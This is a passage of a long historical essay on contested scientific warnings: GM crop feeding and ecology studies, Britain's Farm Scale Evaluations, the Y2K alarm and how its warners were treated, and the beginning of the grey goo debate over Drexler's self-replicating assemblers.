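
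Harry Kuiper and two Dutch colleagues argued in the same issue that the experiment could not support this conclusion. The diets were short of protein, the modified potatoes differed from the ordinary ones in starch and other ways, and six rats is a very small sample. Five of the Lancet's six reviewers had nevertheless favoured publishing the study, which did not include the claims about growth and immunity that had frightened television viewers.

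No one has repeated the experiment with the same potatoes, which never went on sale. The closest later test is a 90-day study of rice with the snowdrop lectin gene, which Morten Poulsen and colleagues published in 2007. Rats fed this rice differed in several ways from rats fed ordinary rice, mostly because they drank more, but the researchers saw no harm. They said they could not declare the rice safe because they had not included a diet of ordinary rice with added lectin, the kind of comparison Pusztai had included nine years earlier.

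The critics had a strong case against the potato study, but the institute silenced Pusztai before outside scientists had seen his data. Silencing him gave the public a reason to suspect a cover-up and did not help establish whether he was right.

### Gilles-Éric Séralini's rats

Gilles-Éric Séralini, a molecular biologist at the University of Caen, published his findings in a journal but tried to control the news coverage. In September 2012, he and his colleagues reported in Food and Chemical Toxicology that rats developed more tumours and died earlier if they ate NK603, a herbicide-tolerant maize, or drank water containing the weedkiller Roundup. Journalists who wanted an early copy had to promise not to show it to other scientists. The first stories therefore included very little independent comment, and they carried photographs of rats with enormous tumours.

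The team had followed 200 rats for two years, much longer than the usual 90 days. But it had divided them into twenty groups of ten, with only one control group for each sex, and used Sprague-Dawley rats, which develop many tumours as they age. By the average age at which the controls died, two of the ten control females had died, compared with seven of ten in the worst-affected group on GM maize. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time, according to a standard statistical test. There were nine treated groups of females, so one bad group was not very surprising. The harm also did not rise steadily with the dose.

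EFSA and six French national academies rejected Séralini's study within weeks. He replied that Monsanto had used the same kind of rat and analysed groups of the same size in its own safety test of the maize. His complaint about double standards was reasonable, but it did not make his conclusion sound. A two-year study of tumours needs about fifty rats per group, though ten may be enough to look for changes in the blood over 90 days.

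The journal's editor, Wallace Hayes, asked Séralini to withdraw the paper. Séralini refused, and Hayes retracted it in November 2013. Hayes said he had found no fraud but that the results were "inconclusive". Journals rarely retract papers for that reason, and they publish many inconclusive results. Documents from American lawsuits later showed that Monsanto employees had encouraged scientists to complain to the journal, and that Hayes had once held a consulting contract with the company. He told the New York Times that the contract was not in force when he retracted the paper. Séralini republished the study in another journal in 2014.

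Three large public projects have since made his conclusion very hard to defend:

| Project | Maize | Longest rat study | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE (EU) | MON810, a Bt maize | One year | No adverse effects |
| G-TwYST (EU) | NK603 | Two years, with 50 rats of each sex per diet in the cancer study | No adverse effects |
| GMO90+ (France) | NK603 and MON810 | Six months | No sign of harm |

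GRACE started in June 2012, three months before Séralini's paper appeared, so the paper did not prompt all three projects, as people often say. G-TwYST is the most direct reply because it tested the same maize for the same length of time, with five times as many rats in each group. Séralini had also tested Roundup alone in drinking water, which none of the three projects did.

Séralini's paper also appeared while the EU was deciding which tests to require. In 2013 the EU made 90-day feeding studies compulsory for new GM crops. The GRACE and G-TwYST researchers later concluded that these studies rarely give regulators useful information unless there is a specific reason to suspect harm. It is plausible, but hard to prove, that the dispute over Séralini's paper influenced the rule. If it did, a poor study helped commit companies to years of uninformative testing.

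### Did the attacks deter research?

Emma Rosi-Marshall, an ecologist then at Loyola University Chicago, studied the effects of Bt maize on stream insects. Leaves and pollen from the maize wash into streams, where caddisflies, close relatives of butterflies and moths, eat them. In October 2007 she and her colleagues reported in PNAS that one caddisfly species grew less than half as fast on Bt leaves as on ordinary maize leaves in the laboratory. Another species died more often on Bt pollen, though only at concentrations two to three times the highest the team had found in streams. They ended their summary by stating that planting Bt crops widely "has unexpected ecosystem-scale consequences".

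Nobody had measured any such consequences. Critics also pointed out that the two kinds of leaves came from different maize varieties, which might have differed in more than the Bt protein. Within two weeks some of them were writing to PNAS and to the National Science Foundation, which had funded the work, and some alleged misconduct. Rosi-Marshall and her colleagues replied in PNAS that they had matched the leaves for toughness and nutrients. They also replied that they had said only that Bt maize *may* affect caddisflies, which was true of their title but not of the last line of their summary.

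Later work favoured the critics on the larger question of whether Bt maize harms stream life. In 2010 Peter Jensen and colleagues found that the Bt protein in dead maize leaves stopped being toxic to insects within about two weeks, and they attributed the growth differences they saw to other properties of the leaves. The same year Rosi-Marshall's own group compared 12 streams and found that those beside Bt maize had as many invertebrates, and as wide a variety, as those beside ordinary maize. The team suggested that farming had already damaged the streams too badly for an effect to show. In the laboratory, one caddisfly species again grew more slowly on Bt leaves.

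In September 2009, Nature published "Battlefield", an article by the journalist Emily Waltz that centred on the attack on Rosi-Marshall. Waltz described a loose group of scientists who reacted quickly to papers reporting harm from GM crops, often by writing to journals, editors, officials and funders. Some researchers told her that the hostility was putting people off the field. The critics answered that they were stopping bad science from influencing policy, as it had when campaigners used Losey's paper.

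The testimony Waltz collected is weaker evidence of deterrence than Kempner's survey of NIH researchers, because it came from people most of whom had stayed in the field, and she could not count those who had left or never entered it. Rosi-Marshall herself continued her research, and in 2010 she and her colleagues published another paper in PNAS, which reported maize debris at 86 per cent of the 217 stream sites they surveyed in Indiana.

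Companies could also prevent research without accusing anyone. In February 2009, 26 university entomologists complained to the EPA that seed contracts stopped them from studying GM crops without the manufacturer's permission. They withheld their names because they feared losing access to seed. Scientists who avoided the subject in those years may have feared their colleagues' emails, or they may have been unable to get the seed.

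Much of the criticism of Rosi-Marshall was ordinary and deserved. Scientists are supposed to point out missing controls and overconfident summaries, normally in a letter to the journal. A letter to the body that funds someone's research is different, because it threatens their future work without correcting the published study. Supporters of GM crops also seldom campaigned as hard against small, weak studies that found no harm. That asymmetry could discourage a careful researcher even if each criticism was fair.

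### Britain's Farm Scale Evaluations

British scientists reported harm from GM crops in October 2003 and faced very little of this treatment. The government had paid for the Farm Scale Evaluations, a test of whether herbicide-tolerant crops would leave less food for farmland wildlife. Farmers across Britain split fields in half, and the researchers chose at random which half would grow the GM crop and which the ordinary one. They counted weeds, seeds and insects on both sides. They used about 60 to 70 fields for each of four crops, roughly 260 in all, because they had calculated that this would usually be enough to detect when the count on one half was one and a half times the count on the other.

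Peter Melchett had told the House of Lords that Greenpeace's opposition was permanent. Early in the trials, in July 1999, he led activists who cut down part of a GM maize crop in Norfolk. A jury acquitted them the following year.

Of the three spring-sown crops, GM beet and GM oilseed rape left fewer than half as many weed seeds as the ordinary crops and had fewer butterflies. GM maize left nearly twice as many weed seeds as ordinary maize and had more butterflies and bees. The researchers stressed that these differences came from the weedkiller each crop allowed farmers to use, not from the genetic engineering. In 2005 they reported that GM winter oilseed rape had fewer of the broad-leaved weeds that feed birds and bees.

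Both sides largely accepted these findings, partly because each could quote some of them. The scientists had also published their methods before they had results, and an independent committee, with a member from the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds, had overseen the work. This made it hard to complain afterwards that the team had picked the wrong comparison or too few fields, the usual complaints about Pusztai, Séralini and Rosi-Marshall.

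The main objection was that the comparison unfairly favoured the GM maize, because most farmers had sprayed the ordinary maize with atrazine, a harsh weedkiller that the EU was about to ban. Joe Perry, the project's statistician, and his colleagues reanalysed the data and reported in Nature in 2004 that without atrazine the advantage of GM maize would shrink but probably not disappear. In March 2004 the government refused to support growing the GM beet and spring rape but approved the maize with conditions. Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it three weeks later, saying the conditions made it uneconomic.

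## Was the Y2K alarm justified, and what did it do to those who raised it?

The Farm Scale Evaluations compared two halves of the same field, but nobody ran a similar experiment in 1999 by leaving some computers unrepaired. People therefore still disagree about whether programmers averted a disaster or repaired a fault that never mattered much. The answer probably varies by system, and may be different for a payroll program than for a lift.

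### What two digits did to a calculation

Suppose a bank lent £1,000 on 1 July 1999 at 5 per cent simple interest, and the borrower repaid it on 1 July 2000. The interest should be £1,000 × 0.05 × 1, or £50. A program that stores only the last two digits of the year subtracts 99 from 00 and gets a loan of −99 years. The interest comes to £1,000 × 0.05 × (−99), or −£4,950, so the bank appears to owe the borrower money. A program that ignores minus signs charges the borrower £4,950 instead, and one that treats a negative period as an error may stop.

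Errors like these did happen. Martyn Thomas, who had led the consultancy Deloitte's Y2K work, mentions in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) people who were billed for interest since 1900, and at least one person who was briefly rich because of the same error. An automated radio station in New Zealand kept repeating the 11 pm news from New Year's Eve because its software sorted 99 after 00. Software that processed future dates could fail years before 2000. In the late 1980s, the British retailer Marks & Spencer reportedly rejected a delivery of tinned meat because its computer read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900.

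The cleanest repair was to expand every year to four digits, but programmers had to do this in every program, file and database that exchanged dates. A cheaper method, called windowing, kept the two digits and added a rule for guessing the century. For example, a program might read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. The loan above then correctly lasts 2000 − 1999 = 1 year. But windowing fails for dates past the end of the window, and two systems that exchange dates have to use the same window. Many companies replaced their old systems instead, which suppliers preferred because it earned them more.

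Finding the dates was the hard part. Peter de Jager told Columbia Engineering that a bank might easily have more than 50,000 programs, with one program's output feeding into another. When Thomas addressed 60 IT directors from a large British group, none was confident they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors. Former employees had often changed the programs without recording the changes.

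Embedded chips, the small computers inside machines such as lifts and pumps, were harder to assess. Their software was often undocumented, and engineers sometimes had to replace the hardware to fix it. Many chips needed no repair because they did not track the date. The New York Review of Books gave the example of cars, whose service schedules usually depend on mileage or running time rather than the calendar. But somebody had to find out which chips did use dates. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 83 used dates in some way. Only 4 per cent of those, or about three controllers, had a problem with the year 2000. Kraft had to find those three because a faulty controller might undercook food, and it could not have done so without testing the rest.

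Early forecasts of the failure rate for embedded chips were far too high. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 per cent to fail, but by the end of 1999 tests pointed to 0.001 per cent, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. For one oil company with more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms, the earlier rate implied 800 to 1,200 failures and the later rate fewer than one.

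The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a UN-backed body that helped countries share information, concluded that a "failure" in power or telephone equipment often gave managers incorrect information without stopping the service. It regretted that people had too rarely asked "So what?" when told that a system was not ready.

### De Jager, Yourdon and North

De Jager noticed the fault in the late 1970s, as a young computer operator at IBM. His manager told him to relax, because somebody would fix it before 2000. After "Doomsday 2000" appeared in 1993, he warned about the problem full-time, and by 1995 he was giving more than 85 lectures a year. He told Columbia Engineering that people laughed at him at first, and that once they realised the danger was real, "I became the fear monger."

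De Jager's warnings were frightening. In *You've got to be Kidding!* (1997), he asked readers to imagine every computer program in the world going on strike, with no air traffic, no traffic lights and no deliveries to shops. TIME's *The History And The Hype*, published in January 1999, quoted him as saying that "the economy worldwide would stop". But the 1997 article opened with the words "Unless they are fixed". He was describing what would happen without repairs, to persuade people to make them. That is a reasonable way to argue, but listeners can easily forget that the catastrophe he described was conditional.

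As the repairs advanced, de Jager became more reassuring. In 1995 he would have said that he did not plan to fly on the last night of 1999, mainly because he expected faults in fuelling and other ground systems to cause delays. By 1999 he thought programmers had fixed most of the problems. When the Toronto Star asked to photograph him with his survival supplies, he replied that he had only the two weeks' food that any sensible Canadian keeps for snowstorms, and the newspaper lost interest. He told IT World Canada that the BBC was willing to send a crew to interview him at Heathrow only if he was going to say that things were wrong.

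This change followed the evidence fairly closely. The share of the US government's most important systems that were ready had risen from 79 per cent in February 1999 to 93 per cent in a later White House report, and it reached 99 per cent by November (Dorobek, 1999, *Government nearly ready for 2000, administration says*). The charge of fearmongering is a less likely cause, because de Jager had been known as a doomsayer since 1993 and had kept giving alarming warnings for years. Suspicion did change where he spent New Year's Eve. Reporters kept asking whether flying would be safe, and they smirked when he said yes but that he would be in an Irish pub. He booked a flight from Chicago to London to end the questions, and was over Newfoundland when the date changed.

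Edward Yourdon, a well-known software expert, continued to predict widespread breakdowns. His book *Time Bomb 2000* argued that modern systems depended on one another so heavily that serious failures were inevitable. eWeek's *Some Perspective 5 Years After Y2K*, a hostile account, illustrates the reasoning with two systems, one with a 10 per cent chance of failing and the other with a 15 per cent chance. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one system fails is 1 − (0.90 × 0.85), or 23.5 per cent. With twenty systems at 10 per cent each, it is about 88 per cent.

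The arithmetic is correct, but it implies a breakdown only if people need every system to work. If the second system can do the first one's job, trouble comes only when both fail, which has a chance of 0.10 × 0.15, or 1.5 per cent. The argument about Yourdon's forecast was therefore largely about how many backups the world had, and it had more than he thought. Thomas, who took the bug very seriously, concluded afterwards that systems were less tightly linked than people had feared.

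The column in Communications of the ACM that called Y2K a "nonevent" suggested that some experts were so gloomy because years of consulting had made them lose faith in ordinary programmers. It said that clients call in famous consultants only when a project is in serious trouble. The column did not name Yourdon, but the description seems to fit him. It more harshly criticized commentators such as the economist Edward Yardeni, who predicted severe economic damage without any apparent experience of maintaining software.

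Gary North, a Christian fundamentalist writer, ran a large website predicting collapse. LA Weekly reported that he wanted to deny citizenship to people who refused baptism and communion. It added, fairly, that his religious views did not make him wrong about computers, and recommended his site for its links. The economist John Quiggin's *The Y2K scare* (2005) argued that few policymakers believed North, and that he mattered mainly because his presence let supporters of expensive repair programmes see themselves as the sensible centre and treat people who wanted to do much less as extremists on the other side.

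Some moderates also accused others of spreading fear, even as they gave warnings of their own. In MIT Technology Review's *Why 2K?* (1999), a columnist recalled telling a television programme that he expected a few bad situations but not the catastrophes predicted by "the panic-creating people". He had added, "The problem, deep down, is that nobody knows." The historian Zachary Loeb says in KSJD's *Y2K* (2024) that by the start of 1999, people in the industry and the officials working on the problem expected no more than minor disruption.

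### When panic became a risk

In February 1998 President Clinton set up a council, chaired by John Koskinen, to coordinate the American effort. Koskinen had to persuade slow organisations that the danger was serious while persuading everyone else not to empty their bank accounts. These aims conflicted, and the second became more important as 2000 approached.

Officials had a reasonable argument for worrying about public overreaction. If enough people believe that a bank will run out of cash, they can make it happen by withdrawing their money, even if the bank's computers work. The International Y2K Cooperation Center listed overreaction among its four main risks, alongside computer failures, political instability and lost trust in technology. It feared medicine hoarding, bank runs and investors pulling out of poorer countries. The Canberra Times reported that the Australian Treasury considered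 a loss of business and consumer confidence the greatest immediate threat. Some people did stockpile goods, and at least one bank ran out of cash and closed for a day. The Cooperation Center wrote that Y2K officials around the world spent the last months of 1999 mainly on maintaining public confidence.

Koskinen's own statements were careful. In November 1999 he told Congress that American electricity, telephones, financial transactions and main transport systems would make the change successfully, but that "not every system will be fixed" (International Information Programs, *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations*, 1999). Clinton was more cheerful, saying he wanted people to remember Y2K as the old century's "last headache" rather than the new one's first crisis (CBS News, *Clinton Y2K Concerns*).

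Stuart Umpleby, a researcher at George Washington University who followed the preparations closely, wrote in early 2000 that the government's optimistic reports became less credible once it had made preventing panic one of its goals. An official who wants to prevent panic has a reason to say that all is well whether or not it is, so listeners learn less from hearing it.

Umpleby noticed habits that would have encouraged this suspicion. Alarming reports often had soothing summaries. American agencies had long advised households to store three days to two weeks of supplies for natural disasters, but in early 1999 they changed their websites to recommend only three days' worth for Y2K. Inside organisations, assessments tended to become more optimistic as they moved up the hierarchy. One consultant told him of managers who counted a repair as "done" when they had only signed a contract for it.

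He also described a dilemma for local activists who doubted the official line. They risked being called crazy or troublemakers if they spoke out, and leaving their neighbours unprepared if they kept quiet. By contrast, the manager of a large British repair project privately expected only small effects but did not tell his superiors, because he needed them to stay worried enough to support the work.

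Umpleby gave no survey figures, and he had expected at least some significant disruption himself, so he may have been unusually ready to distrust good news. But the Cooperation Center, which had good reason to praise official communication, partly agreed with him. It reported that "bland assurances" had not worked, and that people gained confidence when officials published details of which systems were ready and what would happen if the others failed. Quiggin noted that a significant minority stored water and tinned food despite the official bulletins. Thomas was fairly confident by then, but he also filled the baths in his house because, he said, he would have felt very silly if a Y2K expert's family had run out of water.

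The distrusted officials nevertheless turned out to be right. The Cooperation Center found that national coordinators had almost always predicted the outcome better than outsiders, who had dismissed their forecasts as self-serving. The Center was judging its own network, but some of its examples are convincing. When foreigners worried that Russian gas supplies would fail, the Finnish gas company said they would not. The company depended entirely on Russian gas, so it had a strong interest in being right. Officials can be accurate and still lack credibility if listeners have no way to check their claims.

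### What would have happened without the repairs?

Quiggin already doubted the alarm in September 1999, when he published "Y2K bug may never bite" in the Australian Financial Review. He did not deny that the fault existed, but he wanted organisations to repair only the few systems that had to work continuously and to leave the rest until something broke, a policy called "fix on failure". In his 2005 analysis, he argued that most of the money Australia spent specifically on Y2K was wasted.

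Quiggin's main evidence came from countries and firms that had prepared less. Italy's official Y2K committee did not meet until February 1999. With months to go, its head estimated that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the bug was. In November a British body, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. The American and Australian governments planned to withdraw some embassy staff from countries that seemed unready. Nothing serious happened in Italy, or in Eastern Europe, where he thought governments had almost entirely ignored the problem. Small firms that had done little also reported few failures.

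Quiggin rejected the excuse that these places were less computerised. That might explain the experience of a very poor country, he wrote, but not Italy's, and countries with older computers should have had more faulty code. He also pointed out that many organisations had begun their 2000 financial year during 1999. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35 per cent of failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since he knew of no critical system that had failed in 1999, he reasoned that none would fail in 2000. This method is rough, because a system that fails only at midnight on 31 December gives no earlier sign, but it gave better evidence than most people were using.

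The comparison with Italy is weaker than it looks, because Italy had done more than its reputation suggested. Thomas's lecture quotes estimates that in 1999 Italy spent $2.5 billion, or about $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. The Cooperation Center used telephone lines as a rough guide to how many computers a country had. By that measure, Italy seems to have made about half the American effort rather than none. Elsewhere, spending per line ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, so Bulgaria is a better example for Quiggin's case.

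Late starters also paid less for the same repairs. In 1996 it cost $1 to $2 to fix a line of code on a large business computer, and people expected the price to pass $4 by 1998. Automated tools reduced it to a few cents. The Conversation points out that software companies issued their corrections worldwide, so careless customers also benefited from fixes made for careful ones. The Senate committee added that multinational companies had repaired their foreign operations, that outsiders had missed a rush of work in the last two months, and that many organisations had set their clocks back. Quiggin answered this too, asking why Australia had not waited and borrowed everyone else's solutions if other countries could.

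Official records probably understated the number of failures. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, had reported no incidents to the Cooperation Center's website, although reliable news services had reported many there. Firms had no reason to publicize their mistakes. The low counts from Italy and from small businesses are therefore weaker evidence that small faults were rare, but nobody could have hidden a failure as large as a national power cut.

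The case for the repairs rests mainly on tests of unrepaired systems. In 1997 Chrysler closed an assembly plant and set its clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down and would not let anyone in or out. The British Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. A Swedish nuclear operator reportedly set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. Thomas's consultants found a fault on BP's oil platforms that BP considered serious enough to justify the whole cost of its programme. Thomas collected these examples to defend the work, so they do not show how common such faults were, and some came from news reports he had not checked. But each test showed how a particular system would have behaved without repairs, which the quiet January could not show.

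Some faults were not fixed in time. The worst in Thomas's account was in PathLAN, a computer system that nine British hospitals used to screen pregnant women for the risk of Down's syndrome, which depends heavily on the mother's age. The software had worked perfectly for ten years, but from January 2000 it handled women's dates of birth incorrectly. More than 150 women received wrong results, and women at high risk were told that they needed no further tests. The fault was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusually high number of babies born with Down's syndrome.

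This case shows the limits of "fix on failure". The policy works when a failure is obvious, as it was when bus ticket machines jammed in Australia. PathLAN kept producing plausible answers, so its users did not know there was anything to fix. Quiggin would have exempted systems that needed to run continuously, but a screening program can do great harm even if it does not need to run continuously. It would have been better to ask which faults would be dangerous if nobody noticed them.

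Other items on Thomas's list are less persuasive. He includes 15 nuclear reactor shut-downs, but the news story behind that figure has disappeared, and the Cooperation Center reported no serious disruption of critical services anywhere. The repairs also caused some failures. A botched Y2K fix left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

Nobody knows what all this cost. The estimates use different methods and cover different things:

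| What it covers | Estimate | Who made it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | $500 billion | A Newsweek journalist | Senate committee |
| World | $320 billion | International Data Corporation | Senate committee |
| World, private sector only | $200 billion | Not stated | International Y2K Cooperation Center |
| United States | $150–225 billion | Gartner | Senate committee |
| United States | $134 billion | International Data Corporation | Senate committee |
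| United States | $100 billion | US Department of Commerce | Senate committee |
| US federal government | $8.34 billion | Office of Management and Budget | Senate committee |
| Australia | A$12 billion | Australian government | Quiggin |

Thomas puts worldwide spending at $300 billion to $500 billion but admits there is little evidence for that estimate. Quiggin suspects even the Australian figure is too high. The alarm also cost less than the amount spent, because many companies used the money to buy new computers they would have needed soon anyway, or to make their first complete list of the systems they owned.

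Comparing types of software would have been a better test than comparing countries. If shared patches protected the unprepared, firms using standard packages should have had few failures even if they did nothing, while firms that had written their own programs and left them unfixed should have had many more. If the fault was mostly harmless, both groups should have done about equally well. Researchers would have had to count hidden errors as well as visible ones, perhaps by running the old programs alongside corrected copies. This would have been fairly easy in 2000, while the old programs still existed. But Quiggin found no serious evaluation in either Australia or the United States, and the Australian government's account of its programme was 17 pages long.

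The available evidence suggests that the warning about large business and medical systems was right, and that worrying about embedded chips was reasonable until engineers had tested enough of them. By mid-1999, the forecasts of general collapse had very little support. Quiggin was probably also right that many organisations spent too much on checking trivial things. He sat on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports, and remembers advice to check whether its microwave oven was Y2K compliant.

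### How the warners became hoaxers

Before 2000, the charge of fearmongering did not stop much repair work, because managers had more to fear from being accused of doing too little. Quiggin explained that a manager who argued against repairs would get a little credit for saving money if nothing went wrong, but might face blame and a lawsuit if something did. A manager who spent too much could always say that the spending had worked. Sceptics were also insulted as "Pollyannas", after the relentlessly cheerful heroine of a children's novel.

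Some people in the industry think that fear was necessary. Rob England, who promoted Y2K work for a software company, told Columbia Engineering that organisations "needed panicking" because most did very little until the last couple of years. Awareness had been low among senior managers. In a British survey in May 1995, only 15 per cent of them knew all about the problem, compared with 70 per cent of IT managers, and only 8 per cent of organisations had checked all their systems. Thomas credits much of the change to auditors, who by 1997 were warning clients that they might not approve the accounts of a company that could not show it was ready. These warnings were frightening too, but they were specific and made clear what the company had to do.

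Opinion turned within days when the predicted disaster did not happen. By 6 January 2000, Rankin (2000), in *Rankin On Thursday*, was already replying to people who claimed that the bug had never existed and that consultants had invented it. De Jager said that month that he had received hate mail, and death threats on his home telephone. His wife asked him to take the personalised "Y2K" number plate off the car in case she met "a wacko with a baseball bat". He told IT World Canada that critics accused him of changing his story, although he had been writing in late 1999 that the disaster would not happen because programmers had fixed the faults. He conceded that he had probably overstated the danger in other countries.

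He later said that strangers still told him he had been part of a con. The accusation cost him some business, but he had enough other clients because people who had worked on Y2K knew what he had done. He went back to speaking and writing about how organisations cope with new technology, and said he would do the same again. By his own account, he kept his peers' trust but lost the trust of much of the public. He had adjusted his message as the evidence changed, but people who had heard only the early warnings still held them against him.

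Yourdon removed his Y2K material from his website, explaining that the date had come and gone. The eWeek columnist advised readers to remember this before consulting him about anything else, and gave North some credit for leaving his predictions where people could read them. The columnist also thought that many experts had lied to earn consulting fees, but offered no evidence beyond the size of the exaggeration. Thomas, who had earned such fees, partly agrees. He writes that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat to some extent, and that some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had no clock in it, so that customers would have to buy replacements.

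De Jager complained that nobody had properly acknowledged the programmers' work, although an industry famous for late projects had met a deadline it could not move. Thomas thinks that company boards took computing more seriously afterwards, but that the methods for writing software hardly changed, perhaps because the repairs had been so successful. Umpleby had expected academics to become much more interested in Y2K in January 2000. Instead, the press and the public quickly lost interest, and he worried that academics might never take up the subject. The absence of a disaster explains the loss of interest better than any accusation of fearmongering does, since journalists had no crisis to report and the officials who had approved the spending had no reason to ask whether it had been necessary.

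Y2K later became a standard example in other debates. In *An echo of Y2K*, Quiggin (2009) recalled that global warming sceptics had mostly gone along with the Y2K alarm beforehand, and he could not remember any of them supporting the case for fixing less. Once the date had passed, they began citing Y2K as proof that experts invent disasters. He dated the first such commentary from the IPA, an Australian think tank, to 15 January 2000. According to The Conversation, opponents of vaccination also use the example. Y2K is a poor example even if Quiggin is right about the waste, because almost nobody had studied how serious the computer fault was, whereas scientists had studied the climate for decades.

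Historians have recently been kinder to the people who warned about Y2K. In *Approaching Midnight*, Loeb (2023) objects to the "condescension of hindsight" that treats Y2K as a mere panic, and focuses on the work done to prevent trouble and on how uncertain people were. He has also studied the local groups that prepared by organising food banks and getting to know their neighbours, which attracted less attention than the people buying shotguns. Another historian, writing on the Process History site, suggests that the doomsday predictions may have helped to prevent a disaster. That is possible, but the auditors' letters are better evidence of what made companies act.

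In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Purdue University, where Loeb teaches, published an extract from his article about the outage, which opens with old Y2K warnings about snarled air travel, inaccessible bank accounts and a mundane glitch that stops essential services. Readers might take these for warnings about CrowdStrike.

Quiggin returned to the subject in *Y2K*, 25 years after the date change. He accepted that programmers in large organisations with critical systems had good reason to regard the repairs as a success, but still thought that small businesses had paid for work they did not need. He wrote that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

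## Why did Eric Drexler play down his warning about grey goo?

People could see what Y2K had broken once the deadline passed, but nobody has built the machine Eric Drexler warned about. The argument over grey goo therefore relied on calculations and on how much people trusted whoever had made them. In June 2004, eighteen years after his warning, Drexler called the scenario "an obsolete distraction" in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004). Many readers took this as a retraction, although he still thought such machines were physically possible.

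### Thirty-six doublings

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing chemicals and letting them collide at random. Drexler's assemblers would instead hold each molecule in the right place to join the next, similar to how living cells assemble proteins. In *Engines of Creation*, he imagined that they could build almost anything, including more assemblers.

He then worked out how fast assemblers could multiply, in a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the subject, reprints. He supposed that an assembler contained a billion atoms and could put a million atoms in place every second. Copying itself would therefore take 1,000 seconds, about as long as a fast-growing bacterium needs to divide. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough for one machine to make 36 copies in a row. But each copy would start copying too, so the population would double 36 times:

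2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736, or about 69 billion machines.

All 69 billion machines would together weigh only about 1.4 milligrams, roughly as much as a coarse grain of sand, because each contains just a billion carbon atoms. If the doubling continued, they would weigh more than a tonne after 66 doublings, or a little over 18 hours, and more than the Earth in less than two days. But Drexler's replicator was floating in a bottle of chemicals, and he pointed out that the chemicals would run out long before then.

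Elsewhere in the book he described replicators that could find their own supplies. Tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He thought this could start with "a simple laboratory accident". Like Peter de Jager's early warnings about Y2K, the warning was conditional. He wrote that such replicators might be unstoppable "at least if we make no preparation". In October 1987 an editorial in the home-computer magazine Compute! repeated the figure of 68 billion, but its replicators made copies of themselves from "air or mud".

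### How fast could it spread?

In April 2000, Robert Freitas published *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, the first detailed attempt to find the limits of the grey goo scenario, which he called "ecophagy", or eating the environment. Freitas worked for Zyvex, a company that intended to build Drexler's assembler, so he had a reason to want reassuring answers. But he set out his assumptions in enough detail for other people to check them.

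He began with a replicator that was smaller than Drexler's and copied itself in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed them down, its descendants would use up the carbon in all living things in about 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours. He then looked at what would slow them down.

Replicators released in one place would take about a month to spread around the globe on the wind. Releasing them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut this to 40 minutes, so distance protects much better against an accident than against an attack. The designs then available also needed far more sulphur than living things or rocks contain. This shortage could make copying up to 41 times slower, though a better design might need less sulphur.

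The tightest limit was waste heat. Freitas assumed, following Drexler, that making a kilogram of machinery would release about 100 million joules. He put the weight of all living things at about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, so converting them would release about 5 × 10²³ joules, which the Earth would have to radiate into space. A planet 4°C warmer would radiate roughly 10¹⁶ extra joules per second. The conversion would therefore take at least

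5 × 10²³ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 19 months.

Freitas, using less rounded figures, got 20 months. He chose 4°C because that was roughly the warming climate scientists could detect immediately. Faster replicators would be hotter and easier to notice. If the last doubling took only 12 days, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water.

This is much longer than Drexler's "matter of days", but it depends heavily on the figure for heat. Drexler had suggested that extremely efficient machines might release a thousandth as much, so the last doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling anything. Freitas knew of no design that efficient. Twenty months of warning would help only if somebody was watching and had a defence ready, and he recommended preparing both. He disagreed with *Engines of Creation* about the laboratory accident. He thought a machine that could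 digest every kind of living thing would be so hard to design that it was "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident".

### Joy and Crichton

Bill Joy's essay in Wired came out the same month as Freitas's paper. Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, so people could not easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology. He grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because all three might produce things that copy themselves. The Register (2000) reported that in the worst case grey goo could destroy the biosphere. It also reported that Joy wanted people to give up certain technologies and had suggested checking compliance the way inspectors check for biological weapons.

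Drexler had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from Joy, because he thought the danger called for more research. The inventor Ray Kurzweil took a similar line against Joy that October in *Promise and Peril*, arguing that the developments were inevitable and calling for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight (Kurzweil, 2000). Still, Joy's essay gave anyone who wanted money for nanotechnology a new reason to dislike talk of grey goo, because a famous engineer had used it as an argument for stopping research.

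Crichton's novel *Prey* followed in 2002. The University of Toronto Magazine summarised its plot as swarms of tiny flying robots that evolve, "infect" people and make them melt. Robots that hunt people make a better story than Drexler's replicators, which would have consumed people only along with everything else.

Chemists doubted Drexler before Joy and Crichton wrote about nanotechnology, so the two writers cannot have caused those doubts. A year before Joy's essay, MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) reported that few experimental scientists believed in microscopic factories full of mechanical assemblers. The Harvard chemist George Whitesides thought enthusiasm had, if anything, fallen as people learned more about building at that scale. Richard Smalley said that Drexler had greatly influenced the field through his books but was "now almost a bystander".

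Some of this had to do with Drexler's associations. In 1986 he and Christine Peterson had founded the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit that promoted nanotechnology. It had close ties with cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later. Drexler's manner cannot have helped. At the institute's conference in November 1998, he told an audience including many professional researchers that "there is no controversy" over who was right about nanotechnology.

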